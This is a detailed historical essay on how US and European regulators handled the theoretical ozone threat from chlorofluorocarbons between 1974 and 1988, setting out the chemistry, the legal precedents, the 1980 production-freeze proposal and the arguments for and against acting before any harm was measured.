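# Regulating on theory before harm is observed: the CFC stalemate of 1978 to 1986 and its lessons

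## The chemistry behind the warning, and the events of 1974 to 1988

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray and expand plastic foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that these gases would thin the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any thinning, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. It then adopted no major new controls until after it had signed an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. Policy writers still discuss those years, lately in arguments over advanced AI, because they raise the general question of how far a government should restrict a useful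 technology based on a theory, before anyone has observed harm.

### What CFCs were for

The first CFCs, which date from the 1920s, replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide. CFCs then came into use as solvents, spray propellants and blowing agents, the gases that expand inside plastic to make foam (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). Of the main compounds in the 1980s, CFC-12 was chiefly a refrigerant, CFC-11 a blowing agent, and CFC-113 a cleaning fluid for electronics and metal parts, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposal for new limits (EPA, 1987).

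In the 1970s, though, CFCs were used most in spray cans. Willi and colleagues put cosmetic and convenience sprays at about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) joined in proposing a phase-out in 1977, it expected the measure to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans Americans bought each year. The United States and Western Europe made most of the world's supply. EPA's *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, from December 1976, put the US share of CFC-11 and CFC-12 production at about 40 percent and Western Europe's at about 37 percent.

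CFCs were attractive because they do not burn or corrode, are not poisonous, and were cheap to make. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalled that they had passed all the customary industrial safety tests, which took no account of what might happen thirty miles up. Richard Benedick was the chief US negotiator of the treaty, so he is a well-placed witness but also a partisan one. CFCs react with almost nothing, whether in a refrigerator or in the open air, so whatever leaks out stays in the atmosphere.

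### From the spray can to the ozone layer

The research began with the question of where CFCs go after they are released. The British scientist James Lovelock had built an extremely sensitive detector and found CFC-11 in every air sample from a ship's voyage between England and Antarctica. The total in the atmosphere was roughly the amount that industry had ever manufactured. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explained that he and Molina first considered the three main ways the lower atmosphere cleans itself. Visible sunlight breaks up colored gases such as chlorine, rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, and hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of a water molecule, attacks almost any compound with a carbon-hydrogen bond. None of these processes works on CFCs, because they are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the ground, barely dissolve in water, and contain no hydrogen.

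CFCs break down in the stratosphere, the layer from about 15 to 50 kilometers up. Air movements mix them through the lower atmosphere and slowly carry some of them higher. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 220 nanometers (billionths of a meter) can split a CFC molecule, but oxygen and ozone overhead filter that light out. A molecule therefore stays intact until it drifts to 25 or 30 kilometers, above most of the ozone. At the very top of the atmosphere, it would last a few weeks at most. But only a tiny fraction of the gas is at such heights at any moment, so the average time a molecule survives, called its atmospheric lifetime, is about 50 to 100 years for the main CFCs. When the light splits a molecule, it releases a chlorine atom.

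To see what the chlorine does, it helps to know how ozone forms in the first place. Short ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, and an atom that joins another O₂ molecule makes ozone (O₃). Other reactions turn ozone back into oxygen. The balance between the two leaves about three molecules of ozone in every ten million molecules of air, most of it in the stratosphere. Chlorine tips the balance toward destruction, in two steps:

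Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, which might otherwise have gone on to make new ozone, and the two oxygens pair off. The chlorine atom comes out as it went in. Add the two lines together and it disappears from the account altogether:

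O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Small amounts of chlorine matter because chlorine is a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the same cycle in 1973, while studying chlorine that might come from volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland found a far larger source of chlorine in CFCs.

Occasionally a chlorine atom interrupts the cycle by taking a hydrogen atom from methane and becoming hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl can then remove the hydrogen and restart the cycle. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then, according to Rowland's figure, a single chlorine atom has destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

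### Measured links and calculated ones

Parts of this chain were well established in 1974. Laboratory chemists had measured how strongly CFCs absorb short ultraviolet light, and Molina and Rowland extended those measurements. The rates of the key reactions also came from laboratory measurements. At an altitude of 30 kilometers, a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. Chlorine monoxide reacts with single oxygen atoms about six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. That comparison mattered because atmospheric chemists already believed that a similar nitrogen cycle helped set the natural level of ozone.

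Molina and Rowland had to calculate what CFCs would do in the stratosphere, because no one had yet measured any chlorine compound there. To estimate how fast CFCs rise, they used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column and represents all its winds and eddies with a mixing coefficient. They knew the strength of the relevant sunlight at 30 kilometers only to within a factor of two or three, and they had only a rough idea of the amount of hydroxyl, which governs how quickly hydrogen chloride releases its chlorine. They also left out reactions on the surfaces of airborne particles, about which chemists knew almost nothing. Their first paper gave no percentage of its own for the expected ozone loss.

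In 1975 two research groups directly tested one of the calculated links. They sent evacuated containers up on high-altitude balloons, opened them in the stratosphere and brought the air down for analysis. The amounts of CFC-11 at different heights closely matched the 1974 prediction. Rowland took this to show that CFCs reach the stratosphere and that sunlight breaks them up at the expected altitudes, and the match is hard to explain any other way.

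The balloon samples could not show how much ozone the chlorine would destroy. That depends on dozens of other substances reacting with chlorine, ozone and one another while the air moves and the sunlight changes. No laboratory can reproduce such a system, and Watson and colleagues (1985), in *Introduction and Science Summary*, the opening chapter of an international assessment of the ozone layer, still gave this as the reason for relying heavily on theoretical models. The first half of the theory was therefore well tested, and chemists had measured the rate of each reaction in the mechanism separately, but only a model could supply the final figure for ozone loss.

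### Why ozone loss matters

Ultraviolet light comes in three bands. Ozone and oxygen block all of the shortest, UV-C, before it gets near the ground. Most of the longest, UV-A, reaches the surface, where living things have long since adapted to it. UV-B, which damages DNA, lies between them at 290 to 320 nanometers. Ozone absorbs much but not all of it, so the dose at ground level depends on how much ozone is overhead.

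Regulators treated skin cancer as the main harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shared responsibility for sprays with the EPA, and its final rule of 1978 is among the White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024). The FDA based its case mainly on nonmelanoma skin cancers, which are common and seldom fatal. The same document quotes a 1977 update from the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS), which advised the government on the question. In that update, the greater concern was melanoma, which is rarer and kills far more often.

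A decade later, in its final impact analysis of 1988, the EPA estimated that uncontrolled growth in CFC use would cause nearly 178 million additional cases of nonmelanoma skin cancer and about 20 million additional cases of cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, among Americans born before 2075. Those totals assume that the world would lose at least half its stratospheric ozone by the end of the twenty-first century, so they are only as reliable as the models behind that assumption. The evidence on farming and fishing was even weaker. Researchers had found lower soybean yields and fewer surviving anchovy larvae under stronger UV-B, and the EPA extended those few results to whole industries. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, as Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975, although the regulatory fight was mostly about ozone.

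### The main dates

- June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their warning in the journal *Nature*. Later that year, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, they call for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray.
- June 1975: Oregon becomes the first US state to ban CFC sprays. In the same month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announces that it will give up CFCs.
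- September and October 1976: The NAS supports the theory but advises the government to hold off on regulation, and a month later the FDA and the EPA propose a phase-out anyway. Headlines such as Science News' *Agencies to Ban Fluorocarbon Sprays* (1976) help to explain why some accounts date the US ban to this year.
- March 1978: The agencies issue the final rules against CFC propellants in all but "essential" sprays. Manufacturers have to stop making the gas for most sprays in October, and shipments of finished cans between states end in April 1979.
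- December 1979: Ministers of the European Community agree to add no manufacturing capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12. They also agree to cut the use of both in sprays by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard (1979).
- April 1980: Blum (1980), in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, announces for the EPA that the United States will propose holding its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. In October the agency publishes an advance notice, an early step in US rulemaking that binds nobody.
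- 1981 to 1985: No rule follows. Governments open talks on an ozone treaty in January 1982 under the United Nations Environment Program.
- March 1985: The talks produce the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It commits countries to cooperate on research and monitoring and sets no limit on CFCs.
- May 1985: Scientists of the British Antarctic Survey report that ozone over their station at Halley Bay now falls steeply every southern spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole".
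- 1986: Companies that make or use CFCs begin to drop their opposition to controls, a few at first and then many, by the account of Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Treaty talks resume in December.
- September 1987: Twenty-four countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol. It freezes CFC use at the 1986 level and then cuts it in two stages, to half that level from 1998.
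- March 1988: The US Senate approves the Protocol on the 14th. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, publishes its finding that ozone has already declined over the populated northern latitudes, and it holds CFCs responsible for the Antarctic losses as well.

### What the stalemate was

"The stalemate" here means the period from the aerosol ban of 1978 to late 1986, when the United States adopted no major new controls on CFCs. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) skips from March 1978 to September 1987. In those years the EPA drafted its production freeze, diplomats negotiated, and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA to make it regulate, but none of this changed the regulations.

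EPA (1993) calculated that the ban cut CFC use in American sprays by about 95 percent and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half. Part of that drop came before the ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) put releases from sprays at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, as manufacturers moved to other propellants and to hand pumps. In 1978 the agency expected to decide the following year whether refrigeration, air conditioning and the other commercial uses needed controls too.

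That second step never came. In its 1987 proposal, the EPA explained that the problem had come to look less urgent. According to newer models, rising levels of other gases might offset some of the damage from CFCs, and in the early 1980s a weak world economy and reduced use in sprays abroad kept global CFC use roughly flat. But from 1983 world production grew by about 5 percent a year as use in foam, refrigeration and solvents increased, and by 1987 it had passed its level from before the 1974 warning.

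A few countries had followed the American lead on sprays. Sweden was about to ban them, and Canada had brought about voluntary cuts. The European Community kept most of its spray use and instead put a ceiling on manufacturing capacity, which stops companies from building new plants but not from running existing ones harder. When the two sides met to negotiate, the Americans had already given up sprays, the easiest use to cut, and faced harder choices about refrigerators and foam, while the Europeans still had most of their spray use left to cut.

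The 1980 proposal took this gap into account. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA to propose a curb on anti-ozone chemicals* reported that the EPA thought only substantial cuts in emissions would be enough in the long run, and that it offered "no growth" as a stopgap while it tried to persuade other governments to act. Those governments were slow to do so. Benedick named the European Community as the main opponent of controls throughout the treaty talks and blamed its closeness to a few producers, Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. He had negotiated opposite the Community and was not a neutral source, but he gave at least one concrete detail in support, that his delegation once came across an official Community instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead.

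## The case for restricting CFCs on theory alone

When Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC sprays in 1974, they had a chemical mechanism and a calculation but no measured loss of ozone. They argued that taking precautions was better than risking the harm. Andersen and colleagues recount that the two chemists held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and warned that even a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

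Senior officials soon took the same side. Russell Peterson, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer. He wanted immediate regulation and said that society should not give chemicals the constitutional rights that people have. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," he said. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, called the decision "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Both quotations come from Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a paper that openly favors early action.

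By 1981 manufacturers had taken CFCs out of most American sprays, but the question of what to do about refrigeration, foam and solvents remained. Alan Miller, then at the NRDC, and Molina both testified before a Senate committee that year. According to Morris, Miller said that regulators would inevitably have to decide under serious scientific uncertainty, and that waiting ten years would cost a great deal. Miller advised Morris on the paper, so he presumably accepts this summary. A year later Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Program, similarly warned governments that if observations over the next few years confirmed the theory, the hazard would be a legacy to future generations.

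### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with six premises:

1. CFCs probably destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Scientists have tested several parts of the theory, and those parts have held up.
2. If the theory is right, the harm will be serious and worldwide, and it will last for decades after emissions stop, because CFCs stay in the air so long.
3. By the time instruments can detect a loss of ozone, the atmosphere may already hold enough CFCs to cause much more of it.
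4. People would give up little by doing without the use in question.
5. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can take CFCs back out of the stratosphere.
6. When the possible harm is this serious and the precaution this cheap, a government should not wait for proof.

The conclusion is that the government should restrict that use now.

One can accept this argument without knowing how much ozone will disappear or thinking the theory is certain. But it depends heavily on the claim that people would give up little. Schmidt could call the benefit negligible because he was talking about products like deodorant and hairspray, and he could hardly have said the same of refrigerators. Peterson's remark applies more widely, since it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer however useful the product is. But no manufacturer could have met that burden, because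 no laboratory test could show what a gas does in the stratosphere. Miller emphasized the consequences of delay, which made sense once the remaining uses were valuable.

The public comments on the FDA's 1977 proposal suggest that the two sides largely agreed on how little was known. The agency summarized the comments in its final rule, which is in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I* (2024). Of 34 general submissions, 27 supported the ban. Many supporters worried that no one knew the full extent of the damage, and they wanted restrictions until scientists understood more. Opponents also said there were too many unknowns, but concluded that the government should hold off. One called the evidence pure conjecture and the threat mild next to alcohol and tobacco. The two sides disagreed about what a government should do in the meantime, which is the subject of the last premise.

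### Ethyl and the meaning of danger

It was not obvious that a federal agency could lawfully act on an argument like this. The main precedent was *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 decision on leaded gasoline by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. All parties agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations. But people also take in lead from food, and some children from old paint, and nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from, so the EPA could not isolate the harm done by exhaust. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency found "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children,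 and ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years. Several companies, including DuPont, sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

Five of the nine judges rejected both arguments. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for them, began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it, so a power to act against danger has to include a power to act before anyone is hurt. Wright also refused to set a fixed level of probability. In his view, danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so the more severe the harm, the less likely it has to be to justify regulation. The judges did not put numbers on the probability or the severity.

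Wright relied on a case from the year before, *Reserve Mining*, which was in some ways closer to the CFC problem. A mining company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several towns. The theory that swallowing the fibers causes cancer was medically respectable but unproved. Another appeals court nevertheless found that the waste endangered health. Because the risk was uncertain, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate halt.

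Wright also gave a practical reason for not insisting on proof: "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." Tolba made the same point in his warning about the ozone layer.

The precedent was useful to the EPA but fragile. A smaller panel of the same court had thrown out the lead rules in 1974, and the full court restored them by a single vote. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted how close the vote was and how deeply the judges differed. The EPA's power to act before harm occurred also depended on the wording of the section of the Act it was using. Wright pointed out that the section on national air quality standards, unlike the one in this case, applied only to pollutants with an actual "adverse effect" on health.

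### What Congress wrote in 1977

In August 1977 the U.S. Congress amended the Clean Air Act, using precautionary language to protect the ozone layer. Section 157 of *Public Law 95-95* (1977) covered any substance, practice, process or activity that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere, especially ozone in the stratosphere", if that effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

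The theory had two links, from CFCs to ozone and from ozone to human health, and Congress applied the same relaxed standard to each. It also replaced the "will endanger" of the lead case with looser wording. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) interpreted the section to require only a reasonable probability of harm, not a finding that harm had occurred. Congress later kept the wording almost intact, and it still appears in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Administrator* (2013).

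Section 157 also set out when the head of the EPA, the Administrator, had to act. The agency had to give Congress a final report on the problem within two years. If the Administrator saw a danger before then, he had to issue regulations "promptly". After the report, he had to propose controls on whatever he judged dangerous and make them final within three months of proposing them.

So the law permitted regulation on the basis of theory, and in some circumstances required it. But two qualifications became important after 1980. The danger had to exist in the Administrator's "judgment", and any regulations that followed the final report had to take feasibility and cost into account.

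### The 1978 ban on sprays

The FDA banned the sprays under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the EPA did so under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. Neither agency relied on section 157, and the 1977 amendments left both agencies' existing powers unchanged.

The FDA's rule covered CFC propellants in food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, and the EPA's covered most of the rest, such as those in pesticides and household cleaners. According to the CPSC, about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants fell under the FDA. The commission expected the ban to remove about 60 percent of American CFC emissions. Neither rule applied to refrigerators, foam or solvents. Besides meeting the October and April deadlines, companies had to stop filling cans with CFCs in December 1978. Shops could sell their remaining stock.

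The agencies exempted sprays that they considered essential. The EPA's press release of October 1978 mentioned some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, sprays for electrical cleaning and aircraft maintenance, and insecticides. Between the proposal and the final rule, the FDA added an inhaler for ergotamine tartrate, a migraine drug, to the exempt list and removed a spray for preserving cell samples for cancer tests.

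The most serious objection came from the American Chemical Society, which described the ban as the first regulation based on an "unverified scientific projection" and as "a very dangerous precedent". Given *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining*, the ban seems less novel than the society claimed, but the objection had some merit. Lead was a known poison, and the dispute in *Ethyl* was over how much harm the lead from gasoline did. With CFCs, nobody had yet observed the ozone loss that was supposed to cause the harm.

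In its reply, also in the Reagan Library file, the FDA agreed that scientists should test their models and that it would be wrong to respond to every prediction of ozone loss. But it argued that this prediction had survived close study by government, university and industry scientists, and that full verification would be difficult and might take an unknown length of time. The law did not require the agency to wait for actual injury. The FDA also promised to suspend or withdraw the rule promptly if further research showed that it was unwarranted, which lends some support to the premise that a government can undo its mistake.

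Sprays were easy to restrict because many Americans had already turned away from them. Consumers had started to boycott CFC sprays in 1975, and Berkeley, California, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, passed bans. Johnson Wax broke with the rest of the industry, Gillette and others followed, and companies advertised that their products contained no CFCs. The FDA added to the pressure by requiring warning labels from October 1977. The alternatives were also cheaper, typically by 8 to 19 cents a can.

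Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the federal ban. That may be too strong, since sprays were still releasing large amounts of CFCs in 1977. But by 1978 the market had provided good evidence that people could do without CFC sprays. The ban is therefore a fairly weak test of the argument for acting on theory. It shows that a government would act on a prediction when doing so required little sacrifice, and other uses of CFCs would be harder to give up.

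### The 1980 proposal

When Blum announced the production freeze in Oslo in April 1980, she said it was neither the first step nor the last. The EPA had become more concerned after a recent NAS estimate that the world would eventually lose about 16 percent of its ozone if emissions stayed at their 1977 level. The agency published its plan on October 7.

Robert Rabin, a Stanford law professor who had spent 1979–80 at the EPA and supported the plan, explained the reasoning behind it in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981). By his account, the agency considered three options: wait and see, halt growth, or make substantial cuts.

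The EPA rejected waiting mainly for diplomatic reasons. The United States accounted for only about a third of world emissions, so any solution depended on other countries, and they might use American inaction as a reason to do nothing. European governments had taken at least some steps after the American spray ban, which gave the EPA some reason to think the American example mattered.

The case against deep cuts rested on the same fact. The EPA calculated that an immediate 70 percent cut in U.S. emissions would reduce the eventual ozone loss from 32 percent to 26 percent if the rest of the world did nothing and emissions then stayed at their 1990 level. Deep cuts might also backfire if foreign producers concluded that the Americans had taken care of the problem.

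The compromise was a freeze, with substantial cuts to follow as other producing countries took matching steps. Rabin noticed that this compromise also spared the EPA from having to say how much ozone loss it would accept.

The advocates' argument is incomplete because its six premises don't account for other countries' emissions. CFCs spread around the world, so one country's restriction prevents only part of the harm unless it also leads others to act, and in 1980 nobody could be sure that it would.

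To enforce the freeze, the EPA favored tradable permits, which no government program had yet used. The agency would set a national total and issue matching permits, which companies could then buy and sell. A foam egg carton maker that could easily change materials might sell its permits to an electronics firm that could not. The agency would weight each pound of CFC by its chlorine content, so compounds that threatened more ozone would cost more to use.

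Rabin thought permits were much better than banning more products, since officials would no longer have to decide which products were essential. Permits also compared well with engineering standards. A study by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had found that such standards would miss important uses like car air conditioning and building insulation. The standards would slow the growth in CFC use without stopping it. Permits would also be easier to enforce, because the EPA could rely mostly on the sales records of five American producers. If the science or the diplomacy changed, the EPA could adjust the number of permits.

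The hard part was deciding who would get the permits, and the EPA left that question open. If the government auctioned them, industry might have to pay more than $1.5 billion over ten years, and it was unclear whether section 157 allowed the EPA to collect the money. If the government gave them to producers, the producers would receive a windfall. If it gave them to users, it would have to sort through claims from thousands of companies.

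### Why the law did not produce a rule

Because the October publication was an advance notice, not a proposal, the three-month period in section 157 never began. The Administrator had no duty to propose anything without first judging that there was a danger. *Ethyl* was not much help either, because the judges in that case had deferred to an Administrator who wanted to act, and the same deference could protect one who preferred to wait.

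The EPA soon had reasons to wait. By January 1981, as Rabin noted, new laboratory data had pointed to an eventual ozone loss closer to 10 percent than 16 percent. The remaining uses of CFCs were valuable and often hard to replace, which the law required the EPA to consider. Other countries had not agreed to comparable cuts. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, never turned the notice into a proposal. In January 1986 the EPA formally replaced it with a program of further research and analysis, alongside work on possible domestic and international regulations.

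By 1984 the NRDC had gone to court, arguing that the EPA's 1980 notice already amounted to a finding that CFCs threatened the stratosphere. If so, the EPA had to issue regulations promptly or formally withdraw the notice. The NRDC had some reason for hope, because its motion in 1973 had led the D.C. Circuit to give the EPA 30 days to decide about lead in gasoline.

The two sides settled in 1985, and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, joined them in asking the court to approve the terms. The EPA would announce a proposed decision by May 1987 and a final one by November, but it could still decide that no new controls were needed. The deadlines were later moved to December 1987 and August 1988.

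## The case for waiting for measurements

The EPA could put off its decision for so long partly because there was a respectable case for waiting. Chemical manufacturers, several European governments and some independent scientists thought that a government should not impose costly controls until someone had observed the harm, or at least measured a loss of ozone. People could hold this evidence-first view without believing that CFCs were safe. They could accept most of the chemistry and agree that the question deserved study.

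### No measured loss

Scientists had been recording ozone levels while CFC emissions grew, but even during the treaty talks of 1986 and 1987, according to Benedick, thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. The existing measurements also showed less UV-B reaching the ground, not more. Benedick wanted strict controls, so he had no reason to overstate the lack of evidence.

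DuPont relied heavily on the same records. "No ozone depletion has ever been detected despite the most sophisticated analysis," its officials stated in 1979, adding that every figure for depletion came from a computer projection built on uncertain assumptions. The political scientist Ian Rowlands quotes the statement in his doctoral thesis, *International Regime Formation*, and considers these weaknesses in the scientific case "unassailable" at the time. The European Commission reached a similar view in *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980). It reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had tended to rise since 1963, for unknown reasons, and that nothing yet indicated that CFCs had had a real effect.

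But the failure to detect a loss was weak evidence against the theory. According to the American figures in the Commission's review, CFCs should have destroyed only about 2 percent of the ozone by then, and scientists could not have detected a loss of less than about 5 percent, so the records would have looked much the same whether the theory was true or false. The Commission also conceded that other changes, natural or man-made, might be hiding the effect of CFCs. Rabin answered the industry's demand for measurements with the advocates' usual argument that the measurements might come too late.

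### Changing estimates

The theory was new, and the predictions based on it kept changing as laboratories remeasured the key reactions. In 1976 the NAS put the most likely eventual loss of ozone at 6 to 7.5 percent. It raised the figure to 16.5 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

An official who had held off on regulating in 1980 could therefore feel vindicated four years later. James Lovelock, who first detected CFCs in the air, wrote in 1984 that politicians would probably not have legislated in 1975 if they had known what chemists had since learned. In 1985 two Belgian scientists, Guy Brasseur and A. de Rudder, called the threat "distant" and saw no risk in taking more time to evaluate the theory.

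A British government report of 1979 considered the depletion estimates to be of doubtful significance, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). Yet British models predicted depletion of 13 percent (Harwell), 11 percent (Meteorological Office) and 16 percent (Oxford), much like the American results. The European Commission explained that the two countries disagreed about how far to trust such numbers. The Americans thought a one-dimensional model was good enough because it reproduced much of what scientists had observed in the atmosphere, while the British thought it left out too much of the air's movement to support a prediction. The British had some reason for doubt, since changing one poorly known quantity, the rate of vertical mixing, could put the Harwell result anywhere from 6 to 22 percent.

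Supporters of controls could reply that the loss might also turn out larger than expected. The NAS gave a range of 5 to 28 percent in 1979, so even its lowest figure meant a lasting loss, and it advised against a policy of "wait and see". Brasseur, who reviewed the science for the Commission in 1980, found that laboratory work had only strengthened the evidence for the basic mechanism. By 1984 this reply was somewhat weaker, because the new estimate of 2 to 4 percent was below the earlier range.

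### A few years' delay

In the mid-1970s, DuPont tried to persuade Congress and the regulators that they could safely wait two or three years while research settled the main uncertainties (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic studies. DuPont also pledged to stop production if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

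The best numerical argument for delay was a British calculation that compared ending all CFC emissions at the start of 1979 with ending them at the start of 1983. The later date increased the peak ozone loss from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The Commission concluded that governments could reasonably wait five years before making any decision.

The difference is small, but both cases assume that emissions then stop completely, which no major producing country was planning. A delay followed by a partial cut, or by another delay, would make the difference larger. The Commission judged a five-year wait acceptable, but it did not expect the wait to settle the question, because scientists would need much more elaborate models and could not finish building them in that time.

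Hans Kornberg, who chaired Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, also offered reassurance. In 1977 he said that ten more years of CFC production would, at worst, increase harmful ultraviolet light about as much as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. The comparison may have been fair for those ten years, but it left out most of the predicted harm, because the NAS expected even half of the eventual ozone loss to take thirty years or more.

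It was hard to hold DuPont to its pledge, because the pledge did not specify who would judge the research or how large a threat would count as significant. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, quoted in the hostile case study *Du Pont*, the company promised just as vaguely to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The NAS endorsed the theory in 1976 and in 1979 more than doubled its estimate of the ozone loss. DuPont went on making CFCs, and its officials now stressed that nobody had detected any depletion. In practice, the company's condition for stopping production had shifted from credible research to an observed loss.

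In March 1988 DuPont called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). Nine days earlier, the Ozone Trends Panel had reported a measured decline. DuPont arguably kept its word, since it acted once scientists had observed the loss, but the two or three years it had asked for had become thirteen. The chemist Rowland called repeated requests of this kind "studying the problem to death" in a 1986 interview with Paul Brodeur of *The New Yorker*. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the published source notes to a book, quotes the interview at length.

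### The size of the industry

In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. The US Department of Commerce calculated that a near-total ban from 1978 could lead to layoffs or shorter hours for more than 466,000 workers in refrigeration alone. By 1981 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the main industry lobby, was counting 260,000 businesses that used CFCs, most of them small. The Alliance claimed that CFCs had no substitute in most of their uses.

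The worry about substitutes was reasonable. Rowlands notes that studies for the EPA between 1978 and 1982 found possible replacements for only a third of CFC applications. But the industry's large totals covered all the business that depended on CFCs, and controls would not have destroyed all of it. Making the chemicals was itself a business of about $500 million a year in 1981. The risk to the rest depended on how fast the controls came in and how easily users could switch. DuPont's $8 billion figure is therefore a much better argument against a sudden ban than against the EPA's 1980 freeze, which would have left existing production alone.

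Waiting for substitutes to appear could also keep the cost of controls high. Chemical companies had little reason to develop expensive replacements unless they expected governments to restrict CFCs.

### Acting alone

The objection to acting alone would hold even if the theory were entirely right. Opponents could cite the EPA's estimate that a 70 percent cut by the United States alone would reduce the eventual ozone loss by only six percentage points. Such a cut would have removed less than a quarter of world emissions, and Rabin put the expected growth in emissions abroad at 9 percent a year. At that rate, growth in other countries would have offset the cut in under four years.

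American producers could also point to the effects of the spray ban. Maxwell and Briscoe report that these producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of it, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. Richard Barnett, who chaired the Alliance, wrote in a newspaper article in November 1986 that controls in the United States alone would bring "little, if any, environmental benefit" and could seriously harm American companies abroad. By then the Alliance supported a global limit on CFC growth, but it still opposed unilateral rules.

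Blum had accepted in 1980 that no single country could eliminate the problem, but she took this as a reason for all the producing countries to act soon. Her inference seems the better one. If one country can achieve little by itself, that is a reason to negotiate a treaty, and more years of ozone measurements would not have made American action more effective.

### Governments that waited

In Europe, the evidence-first view was close to official policy. The capacity freeze and the 30 percent cut in sprays became law in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980), which called the cut "a precautionary measure". By the Commission's figures, however, manufacturers had already cut CFC use in sprays by 22.8 percent between 1976 and 1979, so they had to cut only about another 12,700 tons to reach the target.

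The freeze on capacity was looser still. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982) set the limit at 480,000 tonnes a year. European producers had made about 304,000 tonnes in 1979, so they could have raised their output by more than half without exceeding the limit.

European governments had more to lose than the Americans. In 1976, according to Rowlands, aerosol sprays accounted for 73 percent of the European Community's sales of the two main CFCs, compared with 48 percent in the United States. European plants were running at about two-thirds of capacity, and British exports alone were worth £70 million in 1975. That year, Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in the United States, where they propelled less than 5 percent of its aerosol business, but kept them in Britain, where the share was 20 percent.

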